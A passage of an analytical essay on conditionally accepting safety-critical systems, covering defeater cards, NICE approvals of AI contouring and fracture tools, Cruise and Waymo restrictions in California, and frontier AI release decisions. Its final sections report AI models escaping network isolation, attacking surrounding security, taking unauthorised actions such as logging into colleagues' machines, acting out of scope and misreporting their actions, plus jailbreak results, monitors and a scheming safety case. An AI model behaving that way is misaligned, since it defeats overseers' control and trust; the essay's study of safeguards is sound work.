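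In 1986, the Commission's chairman asked Lunney whether experience had shown that the backup worked after all. He answered, "No, I don't know of any experience showing that." Asking the same question in 1983 might have stopped Lunney's waiver, or at least led someone to look for the evidence.

The method has had one modest trial, in which a small team spent 12 weeks playing the roles of safety experts and decision-makers at an invented robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent. They could not justify the original plan to deploy it widely, so they narrowed the decision to whether to invest in further controls and evidence. Drafting the statements also led team members to admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had helped to write. The team devised tests of understanding, but nobody took them, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish a decision-maker who understands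 the case from one who has only prepared good answers.

### Recording doubts

One line in the truck's record is enough to preserve the test engineer's disagreement but not to settle it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate one-page card for each defeater, meaning a fact or possibility that would weaken or invalidate a safety claim. From a review of 46 papers, it derives 16 things that each card should document, grouped under what, why, who, when, where and how. The card also gives the defeater a status, such as open, mitigated or residual.

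For the truck, the challenged claim is that at most 4 misses in 9,200 encounters would show that the detector meets its criterion. The doubt is that staff who watch the recordings may not spot every miss. If they spot 80%, the upper bound after 4 recorded misses is about 0.0012 instead of just under 0.001, and the detector should pass only with 3 or fewer. The card would list the test engineer as the source and, as the proposed check, mixing recordings of staged misses into the staff's work to measure how many they find. The card would stay open until someone has measured this. The doubt does not affect the truck's permission in March, but it could change the verdict in August.

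In one example from Gohar and colleagues, a drone combines several sensors to avoid other aircraft. The safety case treated the sensors as backups for each other, but when one was badly calibrated, combining them could amplify the errors. The card's proposed remedy is to keep the camera from pointing near the sun. The card also records that some airframes cannot do this and that other combinations of sensor faults remain, which shows a reviewer where the remedy stops working.

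Gohar and colleagues demonstrated the cards on the drone and on a molecular device, and published twelve more, but they have not yet studied how other people use the cards. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team documents many harmless doubts and leaves out the serious one. A reviewer should therefore ask which doubts the test engineers discussed but did not write down.

### What critics of record-keeping get right

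Paperwork can take the place of judgement. In the shuttle's readiness reviews, officials held the required meetings and collected the required signatures, but the Commission still found the decision flawed. A longer form would hardly have helped. But Marshall left the damage of 1981 out of its tracking system, and the lack of paperwork did not lead to better judgement either. It is therefore sensible to keep the record short and in proportion to the possible harm. For a program that sorts office mail, the record may need only the failed criterion, an end date and a name.

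Written admissions can also create legal exposure. If the truck injures a worker, the worker's lawyer may use the record to show that the operator knew of the shortfall. This risk varies with the country and the type of claim, and a lawyer should read the record before anyone signs it. But without the record, the test results, emails and recordings would still show that the operator knew of the danger, and it would have no evidence that it had tested a scanner, set an end date and weighed the risk. Thiokol was left with such evidence in the memo of July 1985 in which its engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The fear of liability may still tempt people to write vaguely. A lawyer may improve the wording of the reason, but should have no say over the number of misses.

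A tidy record can still describe an unsafe system. Koch's checks cannot detect wrong requirements or a fraudulent decision by someone with genuine authority. Srivastava wants someone to review the test method, including whether it covered rare and severe cases, before anyone relies on the results. A well-kept record of what the testers did and found makes such a review possible.

The operator could therefore ask an outsider to repeat ten of the forced misses using only the record. If the outsider cannot work out how to set up the trial, the record is incomplete. If the truck stops in time in only five of the ten, the operator should doubt the recorded figure, because a scanner that catches 82% of misses would do that badly only about one time in fifty.

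## Conditional permission for AI in hospitals and on roads

The warehouse operator can permit its own truck to drive. A hospital that uses an AI product on patients, or a company that runs driverless cars on public roads, usually also needs approval from a public body, which publishes at least some of its conditions. Health officials in Britain and road officials in California have both allowed AI products to be used while it was still uncertain whether they were good enough. Neither group calls this conditional acceptance, and each case has lacked some part of it.

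### Contours for radiotherapy

Before radiotherapy, hospital staff outline the tumour and the nearby organs on a scan. These outlines, called contours, determine where the radiation goes. If a contour leaves out part of the tumour, that part may get too little radiation, while a contour that is too large exposes healthy tissue. AI products can draw the contours for staff to correct.

In 2023, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technologies, assessed AI products for contouring in radiotherapy treatment planning through early value assessment. NICE's draft guidance, *Artificial intelligence technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023), describes this as a rapid route for promising technologies that could meet a national need. NICE decides from early evidence whether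 the NHS may use a product before the rest of the evidence exists.

The draft allowed nine products to be used for three years if their developers agreed to collect more data, according to pharmaphorum's *AI can be used to speed up radiotherapy planning, says NICE*. NICE wanted to know whether the contours were clinically acceptable, how much editing they needed, how they affected the radiation dose, whether contouring errors harmed anyone, and how much time and money the products saved. The evidence was missing rather than unfavourable, so it was still unclear whether the products were good enough.

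In the meantime, a trained professional had to review every contour and correct it where necessary before it was used to plan treatment, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. issues AI guidance on radiotherapy planning*. NICE noted that AI contouring may be quicker than other methods even with this review.

The review is in the right place because it comes before treatment, when a wrong contour can still be corrected, and it covers every patient. But none of the measurements that pharmaphorum lists would show how well it works. Counting edits doesn't show how many bad contours the reviewers missed. If the share of edited contours fell from 20% to 10% over a year, the products might have improved, or the reviewers might have begun to trust them too much. Harm to patients would eventually reveal the difference, but damage from a misplaced dose can take months or years to appear. A hospital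 could find out sooner by planting faulty contours among the real ones and, before treatment, removing any that the reviewers missed.

NICE published the final guidance with an evidence plan on 27 September 2023. If the guidance kept the draft's three-year period, that period ended on 27 September 2026. In December 2025, NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to aid contouring for radiotherapy treatment planning* (2023) was still on its list of published guidance, under a new reference number. The reassessment matters most for developers whose data are late or disappointing, because NICE must then choose between withdrawing a product that hospitals have used for three years and giving its developer more time.

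### Fractures on X-rays

In January 2025 NICE used the same procedure for products that look for fractures on X-rays in urgent care. NICE's *Evidence generation plan for artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures* lists four that the NHS may use while the companies gather evidence: BoneView, Rayvolve, RBfracture and TechCare Alert. NICE restricted a fifth product to research, effectively rejecting it for ordinary care.

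The pharmaphorum article *AIs can be used for fracture detection, says NICE* reports that the permission lasts two years and that BoneView and RBfracture are only for patients aged two or over. A hospital can easily enforce the age limit using its patient records.

The decision not to wait was partly due to a shortage of staff. Digital Health's *NICE recommends use of AI to detect broken bones on X-rays* gives vacancy rates in England of 12.5% for radiologists and 15% for radiographers. It also reports evidence that the products may help professionals find more fractures than they would alone, without increasing the risk of a wrong diagnosis.

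In contouring, a person checks the contours the product draws, whereas an urgent-care clinician would examine the X-ray anyway and uses the product for a second opinion. If the product misses a fracture, it does harm only when the clinician would have found the fracture without it.

Suppose that clinicians working alone miss 10 of 100 fractures, and that the product marks 7 of those 10. If the clinicians accept every correct mark, they miss only 3. But if they look less carefully at unmarked X-rays and overlook 5 fractures that they would otherwise have caught, they miss 8, and most of the benefit is gone. If they overlook 8, they miss 11 and would have done better without the product. The product's detection rate is the same in all three cases, so a study has to compare clinicians with and without the product at a normal workload.

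NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025) requires each product to have regulatory approval, including under the NHS's own criteria for digital technology. The companies must confirm that they have agreements in place to generate the evidence, and should contact NICE every year to confirm that the work is on track. After two years they should submit the results, and NICE will decide whether the NHS can adopt the products routinely.

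Yearly contact is a sensible addition, because a company that has not started its study will have to explain itself after 12 months instead of 24. The weak point is that a product stays in use by default if the evidence never comes, much as it does under accelerated drug approval. NICE "may withdraw the guidance" if the companies do not meet the conditions on evidence, but it has to decide to do so. NICE (2025) also promises a review if new evidence is likely to change its recommendations, but a company that collects no evidence will never trigger one.

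The two years end in January 2027, so the evidence was not yet due in late 2026. By the end of June 2026, NICE had renumbered the guidance but left its recommendations unchanged.

### Cruise's halved fleet

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco in 2023, which required permission from two state bodies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and deploying driverless cars, and the California Public Utilities Commission sets the conditions for charging passengers (CPUC, 2026). The city had asked the commission to make driverless taxi companies meet safety requirements before they expanded, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

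In August 2023 California nevertheless allowed Cruise and its competitor Waymo to operate throughout San Francisco at all hours. Just over a week later, on 17 August, a driverless Cruise car collided with a fire truck (Transport Topics, *Cruise to Cut San Francisco Fleet in Half After Crashes*). The next day the DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet until the investigation was complete and Cruise had taken "appropriate corrective actions" (Fox Business, *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet after collision*). Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night. The DMV reserved the right to suspend or revoke the permits, according to Mission Local.

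The cap reduced the number of cars on the road but did not change how they drove, and a cap of this kind delays an accident more than it prevents one. The next serious crash came 45 days after the request. If each car drove as much as before, half the fleet drove about as far in that time as the full fleet would have in 22 or 23 days.

The day after the collision, nobody could yet know what had gone wrong, so the DMV could not aim a restriction at the cause. But it could have asked Cruise to put safety drivers back in the cars, because they can brake whatever the reason for an error. That would have cost Cruise much more than parking half the fleet, and safety drivers do not catch everything, but it would have reduced the risk from each car that stayed on the road.

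On 2 October a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, as IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California* describes. She was seriously injured. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, with immediate effect. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four legal grounds:

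- the vehicles were not safe for the public's operation
- Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety
- Cruise's conduct made its testing an unreasonable risk to the public
- public safety required an immediate suspension.

KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* links the charge of misrepresentation to Cruise's failure to disclose full details of the October collision. The charge is serious for any conditional permission, because the company that holds the permission is the first, and sometimes the only one, to know about many of the events that should end it early. If the company describes a crash incompletely, the regulator may leave in force a permission that its own rules would have ended.

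The suspension was well designed. It had no set length, and the DMV listed the steps Cruise had to complete before it could regain its permits. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver, so it could still collect evidence. The August arrangement had lacked nearly everything else that makes an acceptance conditional. It had no measured shortfall, no safeguard and no date on which the smaller fleet had to stop, and its public record was a short statement.

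### The rules of 2026

California rewrote its autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) calls this the most significant update since the DMV first permitted driverless testing and deployment in 2018. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the DMV may now limit the size of a fleet and the locations, speeds and weather in which it operates when public safety requires it. In 2023, the DMV asked Cruise to reduce its fleet and relied on the company to agree. Limits on location, speed or weather are more useful than limits on fleet size if investigators know where or when the cars fail.

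Other changes make it harder for a company to hide a failure. Since 1 July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule can issue a notice of noncompliance, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond. These notices come from outside the company, and such a source would have helped the DMV in October 2023. According to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), the DMV can also demand information about risky behaviour, and manufacturers must report system failures and immobilised vehicles as well as collisions.

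The rules also opened the roads to heavy driverless trucks. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* reports that manufacturers must complete up to 500,000 miles of testing, submit a safety case, and move in stages from tests with a safety driver to deployment. That much testing provides good evidence about common failures but weak evidence about how a truck handles a type of road closure it meets only a few times along the way.

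### Waymo on the freeways

Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, first sent its driverless taxis onto freeways in November 2025, around Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Within six months, its cars were driving into construction zones.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six times, cars pass ramp closure signs and enter planned construction zones in Phoenix |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has put operational safeguards in place |
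| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones into closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 June | Waymo begins to install new software |
| 25 June | Waymo begins to return to the freeways |
| 5 and 6 November | Cars enter another closure, and one tries to pass police who are slowing traffic |
| 11 November | The DMV bars driverless Waymo cars from California's freeways |
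| 19 November | Waymo files two recalls, with the remedy for closed lanes unfinished |

The account of events up to June comes from Waymo's own filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The recall covers 3,871 vehicles. Waymo reported that the cars sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway.

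The filing is a much better public record than the statement about Cruise's fleet. It gives the number of cars that entered each zone and the dates on which Waymo's safety committee and safety board met. But it contains no failure rate from before or after the update, and no test that the new software had to pass. Waymo itself decided when the cars could return, and in September it extended its freeway service to Austin.

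Under the remedy, the updated cars slow down when they detect that they may be in a construction zone, which does not help if they fail to detect it, as they had before. Waymo's operational changes depend less on the car's perception, because they identify planned closures and make it easier for remote staff to help a car that has entered one. They help less when a closure is not in the plans.

The DMV banned Waymo from freeways five or six days after the November incidents, according to the dates in SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up*. Three cars had entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents came despite an earlier restriction and after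 corrective action. The ban applies to both the deployment permit and the driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026).

Meanwhile, Waymo's service on surface streets continued, with more than half a million trips a week across all its cities. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in other states but kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, which lets it gather evidence about closures while a person can take over.

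The freeway ban prevents cars from driving at freeway speed towards people repairing the road, and Waymo can enforce it by planning different routes, which does not require the car to recognise a cone. But the ban also sends trips onto streets with more pedestrians and cyclists, and Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents, so it is uncertain whether the ban lowers the total number of injuries. The ban is still a reasonable precaution, because a car that enters an occupied construction zone at speed could kill several workers.

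The ban does not fix other weaknesses. One of the November recalls concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand. It follows a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished the software update for that problem on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Rivers (2026) counts 4,488 recalled vehicles, Waymo's whole driverless fleet, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

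An update is weak evidence that a problem has been fixed. The same regulator is investigating whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the known violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the update. This does not show that the update had no effect, because the cars may have encountered many more school buses in the later period.

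The DMV has said that freeways will stay closed to Waymo until the company provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. As CBS News reported it, the condition does not include a figure. Choosing one will take care, because the cars run much the same software and tend to fail together. The 13 entries into closures in April and May happened on only three days, and in November three cars entered the same closure.

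The sample should therefore consist of closures, not cars. To show with 95% confidence that its cars would enter fewer than 1 in 100 closures, Waymo would need to test them at 299 different closures, chosen to resemble those on real freeways, without a car entering any of them. Sending 299 cars past the same row of cones would show little more than sending one.

In June, there was no test that anyone other than Waymo had to accept. The DMV made an independent decision in November, but it has not published a pass mark or a date by which it will review the driving it still permits.

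### Scale, safeguards and speed

| Restriction | What it changed | Delay after the incident | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise's fleet halved, August 2023 | The number of cars | 1 day | The DMV, after its investigation and corrective action by Cruise |
| Cruise's driverless permits suspended, October 2023 | No driverless cars at all | 22 days | The DMV, once Cruise meets its requirements |
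| Waymo's freeway pause, May 2026 | No freeway closures for the cars to enter | 1 day | Waymo |
| DMV's freeway ban, November 2026 | The same, in California | 5 or 6 days | The DMV, once Waymo shows that its corrections work |
| Clinicians' review of contours | The chance that an error reaches a patient | None, because it applied from the start | NICE |

Only halving the fleet left each remaining use as dangerous as before. But fleet size still affects how many accidents a city has. The number of accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, although its crash rate per mile has been falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). A regulator would have to look at both the total and the rate to see that accidents increased even though the cars were not getting worse.

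Restrictions that companies adopted or agreed to came fastest, within a day. A company has the recordings and can recall its cars without a legal procedure. But a company that is free to lift its own restriction may do so too early, as Waymo's experience that summer shows. It seems best to let the company stop its cars on suspicion but require someone else's consent before they return. The DMV took longer to act, but its two strongest measures took effect immediately and didn't need the company's agreement. The 22 days in the Cruise case probably include some of the time it took to establish what had happened.

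NICE's procedure is slower on paper, because it involves one contact a year and withdrawal is discretionary. Speed matters less in hospitals than on roads, as long as a professional can catch an error before it affects the patient. Hospitals can also switch a product off the same afternoon if staff can still draw contours and read X-rays without it. Switching it off may become harder over time. If a hospital with a vacancy rate of 15% stops trying to fill its vacant posts because the product saves so much work, withdrawing the product could leave patients waiting, and NICE would have a strong reason to let it stay in use.

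## Conditional release at frontier AI laboratories

California can keep Waymo's cars off the freeway without the company's agreement, but Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI usually decide for themselves whether to release a new general-purpose model. These developers of the most capable models, often called frontier laboratories, have published safety frameworks that describe how they decide. In 2026 OpenAI had to apply its framework to a model that could break into well-protected computers, and then to a successor that did not reliably stay within its instructions.

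### From a threshold to a decision

A framework usually lists dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computers, and sets a threshold for each. If a model crosses a threshold, the company must have certain safeguards in place. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, describe the ideal framework as one that measures both how dangerous the model is and how well the safeguards work. Whenever the measure of danger reaches its threshold, the measure of safeguards must also reach a threshold, and a company that cannot achieve this should pause.

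A capability threshold determines when a model's safeguards must meet an assurance criterion, and is not itself such a criterion. A model that crosses the threshold because it is good at finding security flaws has not failed, but its safeguards must then meet the criterion.

OpenAI first published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The second version has two levels. If a model reaches the High level, OpenAI may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches the Critical level, safeguards must also sufficiently minimize that risk during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release the model.

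At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It then assesses the residual risk and recommends whether to deploy the model, as *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains. Management makes the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee it.

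The people who accept the residual risk therefore also run the business that profits from the release. Srivastava's rule on independent approvers would not allow this where the harm could be severe. Two sensible executives could also look at the same test results and disagree about whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets an alert threshold for each as an early warning. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), if a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models it develops before the next regular tests will not reach the critical level either. A test result therefore applies only for a limited time, as it would with a re-evaluation date, but it also covers untested models.

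### Precaution before a finding

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The evaluations were only a few days old, and OpenAI treated Astra as if it had reached that level while the question was unresolved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company required its strictest security for work on Astra, monitored all use of the model with tools, and kept many training and testing jobs paused until they met the new standard.

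This was a precaution, because OpenAI restricted the model before it knew whether it had to. A conditional acceptance instead permits use despite a failed or inconclusive test. A precaution usually needs less proof that it works, since nobody is using it to justify a risk. But some work on Astra continued under the new controls, and for that work OpenAI was already relying on them to contain a model that might be dangerous. Those controls therefore needed the same evidence as any compensating measure.

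On 1 September OpenAI concluded that the model, by then named GPT-6 Astra, meets the Critical threshold. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model qualifies if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

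Astra scored 100% on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that some of the test material was in the model's training data, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. While working on these, the model found and exploited two previously unreported flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a protected browser and took full control of a protected operating system. Successes like these are unusually strong evidence because they demonstrate the ability directly. If the model had failed to break in, the experts could not have ruled out that it needed more help or time.

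### The release of GPT-6 Astra

A good record of a conditional acceptance makes clear whether the company named a failed criterion, stated its measures, showed their effect, set a date and published the decision.

OpenAI named the threshold that Astra had crossed but does not regard the model as having failed. It believes the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, so the release counts as an acceptance under its own framework. In practice, the release looks more like a conditional acceptance, because OpenAI first gave the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, with a programme for defenders, Daybreak Blue, to follow. It also expected the safeguards at launch to obstruct users more than it ultimately intends.

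To guard against malicious users, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers that check for misuse, and set stricter limits for accounts it considers risky. It relies on training and a monitor to guard against harmful actions by the model itself. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task.

OpenAI published some evidence that these measures work. In tests with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The share of requests not refused fell from 41% to 8.5%, which is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of eight attempts would succeed about half the time. Much therefore depends on the classifiers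 behind the refusals. *Path to Astra* gives no figure for those, but it refers readers to the system card, a longer report on the model's tests.

A second test checked whether the model would attack the security system around it instead of solving a very difficult task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI does not report the number of tests, and zero attacks in 30 tests would support a much weaker claim than zero in 300. The safeguards only observed during this test, so the result is evidence about the model and does not show how often the monitor would stop a model that tried to attack.

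The UK's AI Security Institute found the opposite difference in its simulations, where GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out an unauthorised attack through the software that a target depends on, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both results can be correct because the models faced different situations. A model that never misbehaves in one simulation may misbehave in another, so OpenAI's result supports a narrower claim than "stays within its authority".

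OpenAI set no date for reassessing the release. It has a team that investigates new jailbreaks around the clock, and its findings could trigger a reassessment, but if nobody finds anything, the permission continues. The limits on the strongest functions have no end date either, so OpenAI can loosen them whenever it considers the safeguards good enough. It will face pressure to do so because the safeguards can also stop legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) explains that ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a task that runs through the API stops.

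OpenAI published the decision. *Path to Astra* appeared two days before the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which has sections on evaluations by the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research.

### Restarting work inside the company

The closest match to conditional acceptance was a release for internal use only. In July 2026 OpenAI let its staff resume limited use of a long-task model that had earlier taken unauthorised actions. It first replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new monitoring in place. The monitoring caught considerably more of the unauthorised actions than before, and OpenAI judged all those it missed to be of low severity.

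A replay is a sensible first test because it uses real failures. However, the company already knew about these failures when it built the monitoring, so the replay is weaker evidence of how well the monitoring would catch new ones. The severity ratings may also be too mild. In one of the misses, the model tried for no good reason to log in to other employees' machines. The attempt failed, but a similar one might succeed on a system with weaker protection. Srivastava's practice of judging severity as if there were no safeguards would probably give the attempt a higher rating.

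In August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. It reviewed its paused research jobs one by one and restarted those it judged safe under the new controls. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. A job that restarts only once it meets the requirements has failed, been repaired and then passed, so it has not been conditionally accepted. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training environments that summer and restarted them in stages, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Restarting in stages limits how much work a mistaken decision affects.

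The rules OpenAI published in August expected staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was a false alarm. On 20 September, a model in training got around its network isolation. According to Mint, the monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours before it stopped. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report, describes how OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days and later built a central control that can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds.

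### A model that stayed unreleased

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and for telling users what it had done (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). In tests, it sometimes acted without asking permission or used outside tools when this was unsafe. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model did worse on these points than GPT-6 Astra.

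The new model was better than earlier ones at persisting with difficult tasks. Jain described a trade-off between this persistence and staying within scope. OpenAI treated staying within scope as a pass-or-fail requirement, whereas an additive score might have let the gain in persistence offset the loss in staying within scope.

Rejection also seems right because the failure would have weakened one of the safeguards that might otherwise have compensated for it. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the model continues, and that review is less reliable when the model misreports what it has done. OpenAI could also keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime, so users lost little. The company hopes to train the same base model further, so Srivastava would call this decision Remediate.

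| Question | Release of GPT-6 Astra | Restart of training, August | Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI name a failed criterion? | It named a crossed threshold but considers the release criterion met | Yes, new security requirements | Yes, in words but without figures |
| Did it state measures? | Yes | Yes | None needed |
| Did it show their effect? | Partly, mostly for the model's own behaviour | It reported attack tests but not their results | Does not apply |
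| Did it set a date? | No | No, each job waited until it met the requirements | None needed |
| Did it publish the decision? | Yes | Yes | Yes, in statements to the press |

### Vetoes over training

On the day it confirmed the shelving, the company published guidelines for deciding whether a training run may continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities emerge at each level and make aviation's level of rigor hard to match.

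Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) summarises the procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. Someone from another team writes a dissent report that looks for weaknesses in the safety case and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. A new problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, triggers a plan to pause all affected runs.

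These rules include several safeguards that the decision to release Astra lacked. The dissent report helps doubts reach the people making the decision, and the automatic pause makes stopping the default. Giving each reviewer a veto is a conjunctive rule applied to people, since one reviewer's enthusiasm cannot offset another's objection. However, the reviewers all work for the same company and may share its view of how urgent the next model is. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them, and they cover neither internal nor external deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. They would therefore not have applied to the release of either Astra model.

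By November OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from there to the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes these stages and says decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. The word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions the group has to see.

### What twelve frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI compared the frameworks of 12 companies with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on 65 weighted criteria and gave quotations and reasons for each score. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

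| Area | Median score | Score with the best practice of any company |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |

The governance gap is the easiest to close, because companies can copy what other industries and their own competitors already do. Yet seven of the twelve frameworks scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail a role like that of an executive risk officer, a senior manager who oversees risk. Many frameworks also left it unclear who makes the final decision or who can veto it.

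The most serious weakness for conditional acceptance is that every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Without a limit, nobody can work out how good a safeguard has to be. The warehouse operator could do so for its scanner only because it had set a limit on misses. A developer's promise to avoid "unacceptable" risk does not set a limit that can be used in this calculation.

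The scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and a company may do more or less than that. They also depend on the researchers' judgement and on a benchmark whose lead author, Siméon Campos, helped to write the study. Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026, so its score of 34% applies to an earlier version. The finding about risk tolerance is harder to dismiss, because all twelve frameworks have the same gap.

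### An outside review of a safety case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six reviewers examined the safety case, each working about one day a week for three months with little contact with the company.

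The argument has two premises. To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans (S) and awareness of its own situation (A). Tests indicate that the model lacks at least one of them. With H for severe harm,

H → (S ∧ A), and ¬S ∨ ¬A, therefore ¬H.

The logic is valid, so the reviewers looked for cases of severe harm that involved no stealth. They cite the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which one faulty update crashed 8.5 million computers and cost perhaps $2 billion or more in Britain alone. If such a change can pass ordinary checks by accident, a model with access to the same systems might get a harmful change through without exceptional stealth. Their other example, Knight Capital, is weaker because the firm lost more than $460 million by their figure, which is below their own $1 billion threshold for a severe loss.

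The reviewers had to choose a figure for severe harm because the safety case does not define it. The case also covers "internal deployment" without stating whether this means a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not establish whether anyone had used the case to make a decision about the model or whether it was only a research exercise.

The reviewers' point about time is the most relevant to conditional acceptance. A safety case based on a model's inability to do something is no longer valid once the model can do it, and developers constantly work to make models more capable. Some of the abilities in question, such as situational awareness, also make a model more useful. The reviewers therefore want the company to justify how long the case remains valid and to argue which observed behaviour would invalidate it. These requirements correspond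 to the re-evaluation date and triggers described for the warehouse truck.

They praise DeepMind for publishing an argument clear enough to criticize. A company that publishes only its conclusion will receive fewer objections, but that doesn't mean its reasoning is better.

### Acceptance as an open problem

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and sorts the unsolved problems into three types: those on which scientists disagree, those where the practice of AI companies conflicts with established risk management, and those where people agree on what to do but do not do it. The unsolved problems include how to determine whether a risk is acceptable and how to decide on deployment.

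In the standards the researchers follow, an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it has any results. The standards also separate acceptance from mitigation, because accepting a risk does not reduce harm. Frontier developers obscure this distinction when they combine a safeguard and a decision to proceed in one sentence, as in "we believe the safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk". A reader cannot tell how much risk the safeguards have removed and how much the company has accepted.

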